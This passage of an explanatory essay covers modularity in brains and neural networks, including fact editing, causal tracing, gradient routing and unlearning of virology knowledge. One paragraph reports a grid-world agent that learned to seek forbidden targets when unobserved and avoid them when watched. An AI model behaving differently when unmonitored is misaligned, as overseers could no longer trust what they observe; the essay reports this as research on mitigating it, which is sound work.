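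A better control used real tasks that share much of their computation, such as choosing the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052. These tasks didn't dissociate even though the networks receive a separate input cue for each task, which also counts against the explanation that removing a subspace just deletes a task's cue.

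Two weaknesses remain. While training each map for these 11-task networks, Saha and colleagues saved the version that produced the largest selective losses. They calculated the final index on new trials, which guards against lucky results, but they still selected maps for the property they wanted to demonstrate. Their controls also don't include networks with random connections, which exposed the problem in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. A suitable control would keep a recurrent network's internal connections random and train only its output. Motion and colour enter the network through different inputs, so they might stay separable without any learning. If a map could dissociate the tasks equally well in such a network, the separation would come from the inputs rather than from anything the network had learned.

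The results on rewording suggest a further control for language models. Researchers could train the map on one set of sentence templates, remove the grammar subspace, and test the model on new templates. If the removal impaired the model's grammar only on the original templates, the subspace would be specific to those templates and not to grammar.

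## Whether one part can be changed without changing the others

A less drastic test of independence than removing a neuron or a subspace is to change one process slightly and check that another stays the same. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, defined modules by this separate modifiability. To show that processes A and B are separate modules, an experimenter needs one factor that changes A but not B, and another that changes B but not A.

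In one of Sternberg's examples, six people saw a letter or a digit on the left or the right. Its position told them which hand to use, and its category told them whether to respond at all. The experimenters made the choice of hand harder by pairing each side with the opposite hand, and made the decision to respond harder by using letters and digits that were difficult to tell apart. Electrical activity over the motor cortex showed how long each process took:

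| What became harder | Extra time to choose a hand | Extra time to decide whether to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a hand | 121 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Telling letters from digits | 2.5 ms | 43 ms |

Each change greatly affected one process and barely affected the other. But Sternberg warns that failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. With only six people, the true size of the measured 2.5 ms effect could be as much as 15 ms. Similarly, if an edited language model passes a short test of its other abilities, that is weak evidence that the edit didn't affect them.

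Sternberg's later article, *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011), calls this criterion far weaker than Fodor's list and adds that domain specificity seems to imply it.

### How this differs from dissociation

A double dissociation compares two tasks, whereas Sternberg compares two processes within one task. In one double dissociation, people ran their fingers over patterns of dots and judged either how rough the patterns were or how far apart the dots were. Magnetic stimulation of the brain's touch area affected only the roughness judgements, and stimulation of the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, affected only the distance judgements. But each task involves moving the fingers, forming an impression, picking out one property and turning it into a number. The double dissociation doesn't show which of these stages differ between the tasks, or even that the stages are separate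 processes.

Sternberg also wants factors that change how a process runs without replacing it with another. This requirement matters for networks too, because a small change is less likely than an ablation to push later layers into states they don't normally reach.

Measurement is the harder problem, because often the only available measure, such as reaction time, reflects both processes at once. If their contributions add up, changing both factors together should have an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. In a study of word recognition, two factors changed a brain signal by 1.3 and 2.1 microvolts, and their combined effect differed from the sum by only about 0.01 microvolts. This is good evidence for two modules because electrical sources in the brain add up as a matter of physics. The outputs of a transformer's components also add up in the residual stream, but later components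 respond to the total, so the effects on the model's final answer may not add up.

*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on Sternberg's article, points out that Sternberg worked out what data to expect if there are modules. Experimenters usually want to infer the number of modules from the data, and the comment argues that this reverses which patterns of data are most useful.

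### The argument from design

Carruthers's argument from design gives a reason to expect separately modifiable parts before doing any experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly like this:

1. Biological systems are designed systems that evolution builds up in small steps.
2. Complex systems of this kind need to consist of parts that can change separately and work on their own.
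3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind probably consists of such parts.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. The vision scientist David Marr gave a reason for that step in 1976, which Sternberg's 2011 article quotes. If a system doesn't consist of nearly independent parts, a small improvement in one place needs "many simultaneous compensating changes elsewhere". Evolution is unlikely to produce all of those changes at once.

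Woodward and Cowie had already attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* (2004), a reply to an earlier essay by Carruthers. They distinguish "mosaic" traits, which can evolve with little change to the rest of the organism, from "connected" traits, which can't. Skin colour is probably a mosaic trait. Having two lungs is a connected trait, because the genes that control the number of lungs also control the symmetry of the whole body. Many mental abilities may also be connected traits. Across species, the sizes of different brain structures vary together predictably, which suggests that evolution can't easily enlarge the region for one ability alone.

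The example of the lungs shows that complex organisms can evolve even if some of their traits can't be modified separately, so the second step is too strong as a general rule. The evidence about brain size is less decisive, because evolution might change the wiring inside a region even if it can't change the region's size independently.

Woodward and Cowie also object to the assumption that each job has its own mechanism. Evolution often gives an old structure a new job, as when feathers that had evolved for warmth became useful for flight. Jobs also contain other jobs. To judge how many things are in view, a person has to pick out objects, which requires perceiving edges and depth. Depth perception also helps in detecting motion, so changing it would affect several abilities at once. Woodward and Cowie conclude that parts that can evolve separately can't necessarily break down separately,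 or vice versa.

*Structural flaws* (2008) adds that even if a modular mind were the best design, this alone would not show that such a mind evolved. It accepts that the argument might make modules more likely, but argues that it is too weak to support the kind of modularity Carruthers defends.

### Whether the argument applies to training

Training also builds a complex system in many small steps, so the first premise applies fairly well to neural networks, but the second does not. At each step, gradient descent estimates how every weight affects the network's error, then adjusts all the weights together. The simultaneous compensating changes that Marr described are hard for evolution to find, but every training step makes them, at least approximately.

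A network with two weights shows why this matters. Suppose tasks A and B both use both weights. Let gA and gB be their gradients, which list how fast each task's error rises as each weight increases. If η is a small number that sets the size of the step, one training step on both tasks changes the errors by about

change in A's error = −η × (gA · gA + gA · gB)

change in B's error = −η × (gB · gB + gA · gB)

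Suppose the gradients of the error on tasks A and B are gA = (2, 1) and gB = (−1, 1), so gA · gB is −1. A small training step on both tasks together, with learning rate η, lowers the error on A by about 4η and the error on B by about η. But a step on B alone changes A's error by about −η × (gA · gB), which raises it by η. The network can therefore improve at both tasks when trained on them together, even though training it on B alone would make it worse at A.

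Training would leave the two tasks independent if gA · gB were zero, for example because the tasks used different weights. Interference slows learning, so there is some pressure toward separating the tasks. In the example, the error on A would have fallen by 5η without task B. Han and colleagues expect models to develop separate neurons for this reason. But a small enough step reduces the total error however much the tasks share, so training can succeed without modules. The lack of modules matters mainly when someone wants to change the finished model.

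### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Editing a single fact is a practical test of separate modifiability, because the new answer should appear while unrelated answers stay the same. The developers of ROME, the editing method mentioned earlier, chose which layer to edit by first looking for where the model stores facts. They used causal tracing, which works like this:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In one example, it gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
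2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy version again, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers seem to carry.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability)

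If restoring some layers brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 46.2%, the effect would be 0.5.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used ROME to replace each one with a falsehood, trying nine layers. Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was stronger. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

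ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there may have been little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit imitated the tracing procedure by making the model produce the right answer from a noisy input.

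Their tentative explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Information builds up over the layers, and an edit to one layer may override what others contribute. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, though many researchers had used edits as evidence of this.

### Side effects of an edit

Sternberg's criterion requires an edit to change the right answer and leave everything else alone. Hase and colleagues measured the second requirement with a neighbourhood score. If an edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in from France to Italy, its answer for Marseille should still be France. The score is 1 if the probability of "Italy" for Marseille hasn't changed, and 0 if it has changed as much as it could. Tracing did not predict this score either.

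A good neighbourhood score is still fairly weak evidence of separate modifiability. The score only covers similar subjects and the same kind of fact, so it would miss damage to grammar or arithmetic. It is also unclear how much an edit should leave unchanged. If an edit changes a university's location from Madrid to Sweden, a model that still predicts lectures in Spanish would be inconsistent, but if that prediction changes too, the edit has spread. Facts depend on each other in ways that the two processes in Sternberg's experiment did not.

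Larger units aren't cleaner targets for model editing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to their tasks, and it lists model editing among the applications that assume circuits are modular.

### Retraining as a test of removal

Removing an ability is harder than editing a fact. An edit can succeed by overriding what the model has stored, but a removal has to disable everything that supports the ability. A model may fail a test of the ability and still contain most of what it needs to pass.

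Researchers test whether they have removed an ability from a model by briefly retraining the model on a few examples of it. If the ability returns quickly, they had probably only suppressed it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, report that most methods of removing knowledge from finished models fail this test. They cite a study in which models relearned a concept very quickly after researchers pruned the neurons for it.

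The test needs a baseline, because even a model that never had an ability might learn it quickly from related knowledge. The best baseline is a model trained from scratch without the relevant data.

### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues choose during training where the model will learn something, so they don't have to find the module afterwards. They multiply the gradients for chosen data by a mask. Where the mask is 1, the data change the network as usual, and where it is 0, the data have no effect. The mask affects only where learning happens, and the network still uses all its parts to produce an answer.

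They first tried this on a small network that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilt the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that discouraged large values. A separate network that received only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training would not have produced this separation. When they trained an ordinary version on only one set of digits, its code could be used to rebuild the other set as well.

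In a language model with 28 million parameters, they tried to remove the ability to predict children's stories about forests and trees, which made up 20% of the training data:

1. Add new neurons to certain layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, reduce how much the original neurons in those layers learn, sometimes so far that they unlearn.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on other stories to repair the general damage.

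To test the removal, they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. When they had labelled every forest story in the training data, leaving those stories out and training from scratch was the most robust method. After a correction for its general loss of performance, gradient routing was about as robust as RMU, which corrupts a finished model's representations of the unwanted material. Building in a module therefore had no clear advantage over changing the finished model, though combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

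Gradient routing did better when some forest stories had no label, beating every other method. One of those methods left the labelled stories out of training, but the model still learned about forests from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the new neurons also help to predict unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the model learns less about forests. They call this absorption. Gradient routing also made the model perform worse on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data they routed.

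A similar effect appeared in a model with 303 million parameters. Only the word "California" was routed to a single dimension of the residual stream, but related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with it.

The largest test used a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and then deleted those neurons. They trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text to repair it, then for up to 20 steps on two examples of the biology text they wanted it to forget. The table shows how much the model's prediction error (its loss) rose compared with the intact model:

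| Text | Just after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, not counting the 20 words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary educational text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deleting the neurons at first harmed ordinary text even more than biology. After the repair, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token was about 17% below its original level on biology and 3% below on ordinary text. This is good evidence that the deleted neurons had held something particular to biology beyond the 20 words. But most of the loss had gone away after very little training, so the result is weak evidence that the model could no longer learn to do harm. Comparing the model with one that had never seen any virology would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

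Cloud and colleagues also built modules for behaviour. They trained an agent to reach two kinds of square on a grid, marked "diamond" and "ghost", though they wanted it to reach only diamonds. The training signal often didn't show which kind the agent had reached, and the agent could tell when it would be unobserved in this way. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts when observed and seek them when unobserved. With gradient routing, the two behaviours developed in separate parts, and using only the diamond part made the agent prefer diamonds even when unobserved. The agent performed well when just 5% of cases were observed, but the setting was far simpler than any a language model faces.

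### The Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built modules into language models that had already finished their original training. The lead author also led the work on localisers for language models. The researchers made four copies of every layer, called experts, and added a router that sends each token to one expert per layer. They intended the experts to resemble four brain networks, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Training had three stages:

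1. Train the experts on 3,055 worked answers. Another language model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should handle it, and only that expert processed the sentence's tokens in full.
2. Freeze the experts and train the router on the same answers.
3. Train the whole system on 939,000 general examples, with the router choosing the experts.

The experts largely kept their specialities through the third stage, although nothing in that stage required them to. This suggests that a little early guidance can have a lasting effect. Structure alone would be a weaker guarantee of specialisation, as the experiments on networks with two groups of neurons showed.

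In models built from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. On broader tests, however, some groups of questions depended on several experts. Removing the language expert lowered accuracy on every test, so the other abilities all depended on it, as one would expect in a system that receives every problem in words.

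Building in the experts did not seem to reduce performance, since the models matched or beat versions with the same structure but no assigned specialities. The smaller Llama model improved clearly on reasoning tests, while the larger one improved on only some of them. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not shown that the method works on models with more than 3 billion parameters.

The main article does not report retraining the model after an expert is removed. Retraining might restore a removed ability quickly, because all four experts began as copies of the same layer. When the logic expert is removed, the other three may still contain some of the original model's arithmetic ability.

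Removing an expert doesn't test separate modifiability either. A direct test would be to train only the logic expert on new mathematics and check whether social reasoning stays the same. Social reasoning might change even if the other experts are frozen, because their inputs depend on the logic expert's outputs for earlier tokens.

### Modules found and modules built in

Modules that researchers find after training can look more selective than modules they build in. When Han and colleagues zeroed the top neurons for language tasks, performance on other kinds of task hardly dropped. By contrast, deleting the neurons that researchers had assigned to virology at first hurt performance on ordinary text more than on biology.

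But these experiments had different aims. Han and colleagues removed only the few neurons with the most influence on a task, and the model could still do much of it. Those neurons might be a good place to intervene to change how the model does the task. Removing the ability entirely would also require finding the many less influential neurons, which different tasks are more likely to share.

An advantage of building in a module is that researchers know its location before any test. A researcher who searches a finished model for the neurons with the most selective effect will find some even by chance, but Cloud and colleagues chose their neurons before the model learned anything. However, developers who build in a module must decide in advance what they may want to remove, and results depend heavily on which data they route and where. Han and colleagues could study far larger models because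 they used models that were already trained.

Neither approach can separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues give the example of building biological weapons, which requires much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology. In Woodward and Cowie's terms, the dangerous ability may be a connected trait. Gradient routing might remove less of the shared knowledge than a cruder method, but some loss may be unavoidable.

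A fair comparison would start with two models of the same size and training data, one trained normally and one with gradient routing. Researchers would delete the neurons to which they had routed some ability in the second model, and delete the same number from the normal model, choosing the ones that matter most to that ability. Both models would then get the same repair and retraining. A third model, trained without the relevant data, would show how quickly the ability can be learned from scratch.
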